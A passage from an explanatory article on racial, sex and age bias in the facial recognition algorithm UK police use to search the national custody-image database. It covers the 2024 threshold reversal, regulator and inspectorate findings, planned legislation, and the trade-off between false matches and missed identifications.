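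A better algorithm could reduce both errors without treating groups differently. An upgrade in 2021 increased correct matches sevenfold in Home Office tests, though women still had more false positives than men. The police use an outdated version of Cognitec's software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the current version is 5.9, and Cognitec says its updates have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

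The Home Office decided to replace the algorithm and wrote in its summary that the new one "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This alone does not show an improvement, because the old algorithm also had settings without a significant difference in false matches. It produced no false matches at 0.90, and at 0.85 the differences were too small for the laboratory to establish. To be an improvement, the new algorithm has to find more of the true matches at such a setting and miss about the same share in every group.

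### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* bases its account on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, chiefs learned that an earlier review by the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for probe images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained.

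The council's documents record that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's summary lists a new algorithm and reissued training and guidance among the responses to the laboratory's findings, but doesn't mention the higher threshold.

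The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be the wrong person. If the higher threshold worked as well as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 92% of true matches and returning no false ones, then only about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. In that case, nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned a possible match at the lower threshold returned only wrong people.

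But security camera pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's photographs, so the right person may get a low score. In the most extreme case, all of the original 56% included the right person, and the higher threshold lost three-quarters of them.

Scottish figures favour the first explanation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland got 57 leads from 3,813 searches of the same database in 2023–24, or 1.5%. If other forces had a similar yield, most of their possible matches led nowhere. But forces may define a lead differently. A better test would be to rerun the earlier searches at the higher threshold and count the confirmed identifications lost.

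The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. According to inspectors' figures reported by CaraComp, 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That would be surprising if the police had gone back to the setting that gave 14%.

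### What changed in 2026

In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the data protection regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, and called this "disappointing". The ICO later audited five police forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that they complied with data protection law less well when searching stored images than when using live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera.

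Police can sometimes accept a stricter threshold, as their use of live systems shows. A test of the Metropolitan Police's live system in London found a significant racial imbalance at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Some forces use 0.6 for live recognition. These thresholds aren't comparable with those for the national database, because each algorithm has its own scale. Essex Police later paused its live deployments after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

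In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published the inspection that the Home Office had requested. According to CaraComp's summary, inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and didn't always record their searches, and that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

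The same month, the government announced plans for a law that would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The replacement algorithm was late by then. In December 2025, the Home Office had expected it to come into use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can adopt it "from next year". The same announcement calls the algorithm "without bias", which is a stronger claim than saying it shows no significant variation at some settings.

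### A missed lead or a wrong suspect

Police and their critics disagree partly because they count different losses. For the forces that complained in 2024, the loss was a suspect they might have identified. The inspectorate took a similar view in 2025, when it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). Victims of unsolved crimes, and of any later crimes by the same offenders, bear much of this loss.

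Police also argue that a false match does little harm by itself. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both review the candidates, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Gikay (2026) adds that banning face recognition would have prevented police from making hundreds of arrests and from learning how to use it safely.

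Critics point to the people a search wrongly brings under suspicion. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that police use of the technology spread without specific legislation. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, who oversee forces as police and crime commissioners, write in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that forces deployed the software without adequate safeguards. They attribute the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

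Human review is a safeguard only if officers treat a match as a lead. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, wrongfully arrested people after treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds. The British inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on matches, which suggests that the same could happen in Britain.

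The laboratory's results show that the best threshold depends on how bad a false match is relative to a missed one. In 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents 25 false matches and causes 16 missed ones, so it is worthwhile even if both errors are equally bad. Going from 0.85 to 0.90 prevents only 2 more false matches and causes 55 more missed ones. This second increase is worthwhile only if a false match is more than 27 times as bad as a missed one, or about five times as bad if just 15% of searches are for people in the database.

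A threshold near 0.85 would therefore be a reasonable compromise if police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the database were as small. Raising the threshold would lose more true matches if the pictures were worse, and would prevent more false matches if the database were larger. The police would need results from their own searches to know which effect is larger.

The police have much better information about failed searches than about false matches. Officers notice at once when a higher threshold makes searches return nothing, and forces got the decision reversed in about a month. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match, and if officers don't record their searches, some of those people can never be counted. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that the lower threshold does little harm.
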